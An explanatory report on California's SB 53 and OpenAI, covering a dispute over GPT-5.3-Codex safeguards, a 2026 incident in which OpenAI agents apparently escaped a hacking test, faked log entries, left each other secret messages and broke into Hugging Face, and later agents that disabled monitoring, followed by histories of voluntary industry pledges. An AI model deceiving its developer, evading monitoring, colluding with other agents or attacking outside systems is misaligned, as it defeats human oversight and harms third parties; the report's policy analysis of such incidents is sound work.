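OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

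OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts indicated that the model lacked this autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

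The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own, so the company could not rule out that ability. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty, lawsuit or official finding over the release was publicly known by early December 2026.

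If the state did bring a case, OpenAI's ambiguity defence would depend on the charge. The act's good-faith defence could protect OpenAI from a charge of misstating its compliance if its misreading was sincere and reasonable. That defence does not cover a charge of departing from its framework. For that charge, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the text required the safeguards, and vague drafting would help OpenAI. The safety report could create a further problem if it materially changed the rule instead of explaining it, because OpenAI then had 30 days to publish an amended framework with a justification.

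Nolan reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove several violations to reach that sum, and a court might treat one release without the safeguards as a single violation.

The Midas Project could make its case because it could compare OpenAI's public promise with the company's public account of the release. OpenAI had published both kinds of document before any law required them, so SB 53 mainly added the risk of a penalty. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

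### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the Assembly hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The reported facts support him on three of the four parts of the statutory definition.

| Part of the definition | What happened in July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No reported injuries | No |
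| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, but far less damage than the act requires | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control; no reported injuries | No |
| Deceiving the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their activity logs during a hacking test | Arguable |

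The second part requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's clean-up shows how high the dollar threshold is. According to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026), the company was using about 7,000 graphics processors to search training and evaluation data for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At $500,000 a day, the search would take almost five and a half years to cost $1 billion, and a court might not count that spending as property damage.

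The fourth part is harder to dismiss. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked log entries. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

AGORA's copy of California's AI law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, but it did not tell the models to leave the test environment or attack another company. The exclusion therefore probably does not apply, though OpenAI could argue that by testing hacking it was inviting the models to get past any controls they met.

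The state would also have to show that the deception was evidence of a material increase in catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk to include unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, if they could foreseeably cause damage on the required scale. Such damage is easier to imagine after agents escaped, falsified their records and broke into a real company. But the act does not specify how large an increase is "material", and the actual damage was limited.

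The timing of Snow's testimony weakens the state's conclusion. He gave the office's view on August 10, and METR did not publish its findings, the evidence most relevant to the fourth part, until later that month. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not settle whether falsified logs made this one reportable.

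If the fourth part applied, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report to the Office of Emergency Services. If discovery came on July 21, when OpenAI identified its models as the intruders, the deadline was August 5. That date could be disputed, because OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May but may not have understood the deception until after July 21. The 24-hour deadline would have applied only if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it did.

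No report filed under SB 53 is publicly known. KQED reported OpenAI's statement that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this does not establish that OpenAI filed a report. The act exempts filed reports from public records requests, so a journalist could not obtain one that way.

An incident disclosed later may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exclusion for tests might not apply, because the agents were in use within the company. Whether the incident qualifies would still depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much this raised the risk of catastrophe.

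In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. Such monitoring would address one cause of the break-in, but a duty to monitor is separate from a duty to report. To learn about another case like this one, the state would probably also need to widen the definition of an incident.

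### What the Attorney General did

In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in. Around October 1, he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

He sued on November 16 under two older parts of California law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, neither brought under SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about their safety (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*).

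According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Not all of these incidents were necessarily cyberattacks. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the state. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

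Bonta had practical reasons to use the older laws, although he may have had others. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while the unfair competition claim lets him ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up profits gained through misconduct. That claim also doesn't require him to prove that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That failure would breach SB 53's duty to follow a framework only if OpenAI's framework had promised the monitoring.

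The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people who received a misleading statement. An order to change testing practices could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

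A win for the state would strengthen accountability for AI companies, but it would not show that SB 53 had worked. California learned the number of incidents from OpenAI, and nothing public indicates that any had reached the Office of Emergency Services through the act's reporting system.

### What confidential reporting hides

California's Office of Emergency Services has a working portal for reports. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and developers can also submit summaries of risks from internal use. Members of the public will seldom know enough to report an incident inside a company, so the state depends mostly on developers and their staff.

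Officials can pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, so some legislators may know more than voters. Outsiders cannot see how many reports the office received, which companies sent internal-use summaries on time, or whether officials questioned what they read.

The office's yearly incident reports will give the first official figures, starting in 2027. The Attorney General must publish similar figures on reports from employees. Neither has to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public might not find out if a company never sent one.

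A count of zero incidents could mean that nothing met the definition, that developers failed to notice incidents, or that they noticed them and didn't report them. Infobae reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Given those notifications, a count of zero would be better evidence that the definition is narrow than that the year was safe.

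No official audit of compliance with SB 53 is public. In their investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could describe what the agents did but could not establish whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. They could also examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13.

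*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives guidance on carrying out the law but does not grade each company's compliance. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be and how to handle incident information. It concludes that the state must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have since joined organisations with a stake in the answers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

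### Whether companies would have acted anyway

The largest developers would probably have published frameworks without SB 53. Anthropic acknowledges that much of its FCF reflects practices it had followed for years. Its main American rivals had also published frameworks before the law took effect, so the fact that they kept publishing them in 2026 is weak evidence that the law changed their behavior.

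Duties that companies had not generally volunteered for would make a better test. These include regular summaries of internal risk for the state and monthly updates to employees who raise concerns anonymously. But outsiders can't easily check whether companies comply, because the summaries are confidential and the updates stay inside the company.

The law might also keep companies from dropping safety practices they already follow. When Anthropic published the FCF, it argued that developers could no longer quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain danger levels. SB 53 did not prevent this because it does not require such promises. There is no public case of a company that wanted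 to stop publishing and continued only because of the law, so Anthropic's argument can't yet be tested.

Researchers could look for smaller effects by comparing each large developer's framework from December 2025 with its version from a year later. For each commitment, they would record whether it specifies a responsible person, a trigger, an action and a deadline, then count how many commitments became firmer or vaguer. They could do the same for Cohere, which had published a framework but probably falls below California's thresholds. If frameworks covered by the law became vaguer while Cohere's did not, that would support the worry that companies make less precise promises when those promises can be enforced.

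California's influence would still be hard to isolate with such a comparison, because many of the same companies have had duties under European law since August 2025. Anthropic wrote the FCF to satisfy SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", so an improvement in it could be a response to either law.

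## Voluntary rules in other industries and whether they became law

California's law has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show what usually happens to voluntary promises. Other fields have longer records. Biologists set rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s, European car makers promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions, American chemical companies adopted a safety programme, and DNA manufacturers agreed to screen their orders. Only the car makers' promise became binding law for a whole industry, and that took eleven years.

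### Genetic engineering in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford publicly asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, scientists met lawyers, physicians, officials and journalists at Asilomar in California to draw up safety rules. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the participants were making public policy in private, as *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts. Late that year he proposed a commission to study such advances, but his bill failed.

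The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. The required precautions included using weakened strains of bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH had no power to regulate, so the guidelines bound only scientists who took federal money. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a history written for Congress, reports that other federal agencies adopted them and most industries chose to comply.

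Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus that Congress would legislate in some form on recombinant DNA research. By June 1978, both chambers had bills that would have extended the guidelines to all such research, including work in company laboratories, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. None of the bills passed.

The main reason was probably that the fear faded. By April 1977, Berg and other originators of the guidelines had concluded that they had greatly overstated the danger, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to regulation. That June, 137 participants at a scientific conference wrote to Congress to oppose Kennedy's latest bill. The reassurance was harder for lawmakers to discount than a company's claim that its own product was safe, because it came partly from people who had raised the alarm.

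The bills also added little to the guidelines. Nearly everyone agreed that any law would use NIH's safety standards, so the arguments were about administration, and the detailed bills gave opponents plenty to dispute. Local rules were also causing little trouble. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some work at Harvard and MIT but let it resume in February 1977 under standards only slightly stricter than NIH's.

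NIH made its system easier to accept by changing it. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, opened the advisory committee's deliberations to the public and published the transcripts, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. This partly answered Kennedy's complaint about secrecy. NIH made a major revision to the guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. Congress could hardly have revised a statute that often.

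The feared epidemic never came, perhaps because the precautions worked or perhaps because the danger had always been small. Nobody systematically measured whether private companies followed the guidelines. After more than 50 years, they are still guidelines tied to funding, and no general federal statute backs them.

### Car makers and carbon dioxide

In March 1998, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was 25% below the 1995 level of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise for 2009. Together the companies sold about 90% of the EU's new cars, according to DieselNet's *EU*.

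The members of each association had to meet its target collectively, so a manufacturer that sold heavier cars every year could hope that its competitors would make up the difference. It could not be accused of breaking a promise because it had made none individually.

Outsiders could easily check the collective result, however. Manufacturers had to put every model through a standard emissions test, and the European Commission tracked the averages for each association. The European Commission (2010) corrected earlier figures by 0.7% because the test procedure changed after the companies made their promise. New cars sold in the EU in 2008 averaged about 154 grams, so manufacturers delivered roughly two-thirds of the promised cut.

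In February 2007, before the deadline, the Commission acknowledged that the voluntary agreement had failed, and it proposed a regulation that December, according to WordDisk's *ACEA agreement*. On April 23, 2009, the EU adopted the regulation, which gave each manufacturer its own target and charged those that missed it. Manufacturers could still agree to pool their results, but a manufacturer outside a pool could no longer rely on competitors to make up for its shortfall.

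The law required less in one respect than the companies had once discussed. The 1998 agreement included a possible extension to 120 grams by 2012. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) kept 120 grams as an overall goal but required only 130 grams from improvements in engines and other vehicle technology. Manufacturers did not have to comply in full until 2015.

Carmakers may have changed their conduct before the law existed because they expected it. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, describes manufacturers introducing fuel-saving ranges, such as Volkswagen's BlueMotion, as the regulation approached. But oil prices were at a record high and several countries had begun taxing cars by their emissions, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the coming law.

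### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole American chemical industry fell, and in October 1989 its main trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. All members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

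The codes required activities but set no targets for results. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had not expelled any company for falling short.

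To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used reports of toxic releases that companies had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. They compared the 130 to 160 firms in the programme with the rest of the industry.

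Companies in the programme were dirtier than similar companies outside it, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox used a second method that controlled for fixed differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That method relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it was a weak test. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that membership had not sped it up.

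The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. This may be because the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it, or because members reported their releases more carefully at first and so appeared to pollute more than they did. The study didn't measure accidents or workers' safety, where the codes might have done more good.

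Congress never made the Responsible Care codes compulsory for the industry, but it passed separate laws on some of the same dangers. One of them, enacted in 1986 in response to Bhopal, created the public record of toxic releases. King and Lenox needed that record to test Responsible Care, which began after the law was passed.

The association eventually tightened the programme itself. By October 2002, it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the industry's reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The study played a direct role in improving Responsible Care, according to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The outside checks came 13 years after the original promise and still covered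 only the association's members.

### DNA makers and the screening of orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA by sending a manufacturer the sequence they want. A malicious customer could order parts of a dangerous virus, so some manufacturers compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check who is buying it.

In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London under an invented company name. Seven DNA manufacturers formed a consortium that summer. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), they wanted both to prevent misuse and to get "sensible and well-defined regulation" before anything went wrong. A 2004 law had defined smallpox so broadly that they feared committing a serious crime by filling an innocent order.

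In December 2006, an official advisory board recommended compulsory screening standards and a rule that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that complied. Government officials preferred voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and did not need a new regulator.

Competition among gene synthesis companies nearly weakened screening before the industry had agreed on a standard. In 2009, a group of German manufacturers wanted human experts to examine worrying matches in DNA orders, which was expensive at a time when DNA prices were falling. Two large companies proposed a cheaper automatic check against a list of worrying sequences that they would keep up to date. Critics considered it less effective than what many companies already did, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. On November 19, five companies, including those two, formed the International Gene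 Synthesis Consortium with a common protocol for screening both sequences and customers.

The US health department published proposed guidance eight days later and the final version in October 2010. It did not revise the guidance until October 2023. As with recombinant DNA, the first binding requirement was a condition of funding. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House issued in April 2024, would require scientists with federal research grants to buy from companies that screened their orders.

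That requirement depended on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They issued the replacement 15 months late, on November 5, 2026, and it will not take full effect until October 2027.

The new policy is much stricter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that NIST, the federal standards agency, will verify the screening software and test suppliers by attacking their systems. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy covers only buyers with federal life sciences funding, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no such funding.

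Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would set civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Both bills were still pending in mid-November, 17 years after the companies agreed on their protocol. The EU may act first, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect it to adopt a law requiring screening in 2027, with penalties of up to 5% of worldwide revenue.

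Large American DNA manufacturers support a law requiring screening because they already pay for it while some competitors do not. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that AI company leaders Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also signed an open letter in June 2026 asking lawmakers to make screening compulsory. Compulsory screening would make it harder to turn dangerous advice from an AI model into a real pathogen, and the DNA manufacturers would bear most of the cost.

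Voluntary screening has spread unevenly. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, but a buyer who wants to avoid careful screening can probably find more than one supplier.

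### Which conditions went with a law

| | Recombinant DNA | Cars | Chemicals | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure | No | Yes, against a fixed target | Yes, but there was no target | Wide gaps in coverage |
| Disaster | No | No | Yes, before the promise | No |
| Regulator able to check | Only funded work | Yes | Toxic releases, but not the codes | Federal tests planned |
| Companies that wanted rivals bound | Little sign | Little sign | Through the trade association | Yes, since 2006 |
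| Law making the promise compulsory for all | None | After 11 years | None | None in the US after 17 years |

The car makers' failure was unusually hard to dispute because they had promised to reach a specific number by a set date, and an official test measured the result. King and Lenox also found a disappointing result for Responsible Care, but its members had promised only continuous improvement, so a company whose emissions fell slightly could say that it had kept its word.

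The Bhopal disaster led to less regulation than one might expect. It produced a reporting law and, later, a voluntary programme. On one view, described by Basta in the trade press, companies adopted the programme to head off "an avalanche of regulation", which fits the economic argument that pledges can forestall laws. The EU regulated car emissions without any single disaster to prompt it.

Support from companies was not enough to produce a law either. DNA manufacturers have asked for two decades for regulation that would also bind their competitors, but Congress has yet to pass a bill. Mehta and Hopkins point to partisan conflict and disputes between committees, which have also slowed federal AI bills.

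A regulator's ability to check compliance may matter even when the rules stay private. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a self-regulation body set up by American nuclear power companies. That body twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The companies enforced their own standards, but with the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

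### How far the comparison reaches

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, though they can disprove a simple one. The DNA case shows that industry support does not guarantee a law, and the car case shows that a law can pass without a disaster. But because only one promise became a general law, nobody can separate the effect of the measured failure from that of a capable regulator. The legislature may also explain the difference, since the one success came from the EU and the other three cases depended mainly on Congress. All four cases are also well documented and have known outcomes, and forgotten pledges might look different.

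Some AI commitments have become law faster than these earlier ones. California made safety frameworks compulsory about two years after Anthropic published the first one. This was partly because the state asked less of AI developers than the EU asked of car makers. Its law requires a company to follow its own plan, which is closer to Responsible Care with a penalty attached than to the EU's limit of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre. State legislatures could also act without waiting for Congress. They have begun to consider DNA screening too, and one New York bill comes from Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of that state's AI law.

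Researchers can check whether an AI company published a framework, but they have no agreed measure, comparable to grams per kilometre, of how much catastrophic risk a model adds. Developers also hold most of the data. A law that created a public record of AI incidents, as the 1986 law did for toxic releases, would let outsiders test the companies' other promises. California's reports are confidential, so outsiders can't use them this way.

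Funding conditions also give the government less influence over AI developers than they gave it over biologists. NIH could set rules for most of the early work on recombinant DNA because it funded that work, whereas frontier developers raise their money from investors and customers. The government could attach conditions to its own purchases of AI, but a developer can give up a contract more easily than a university laboratory can give up its grants.

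Recombinant DNA also became less frightening as scientists learned more, and Congress lost interest. The same could happen with AI if further research showed that the dangers were small. But developers are still building more capable models, and the break-ins of 2026 gave lawmakers real incidents to cite, which the sponsors of the 1977 bills never had.
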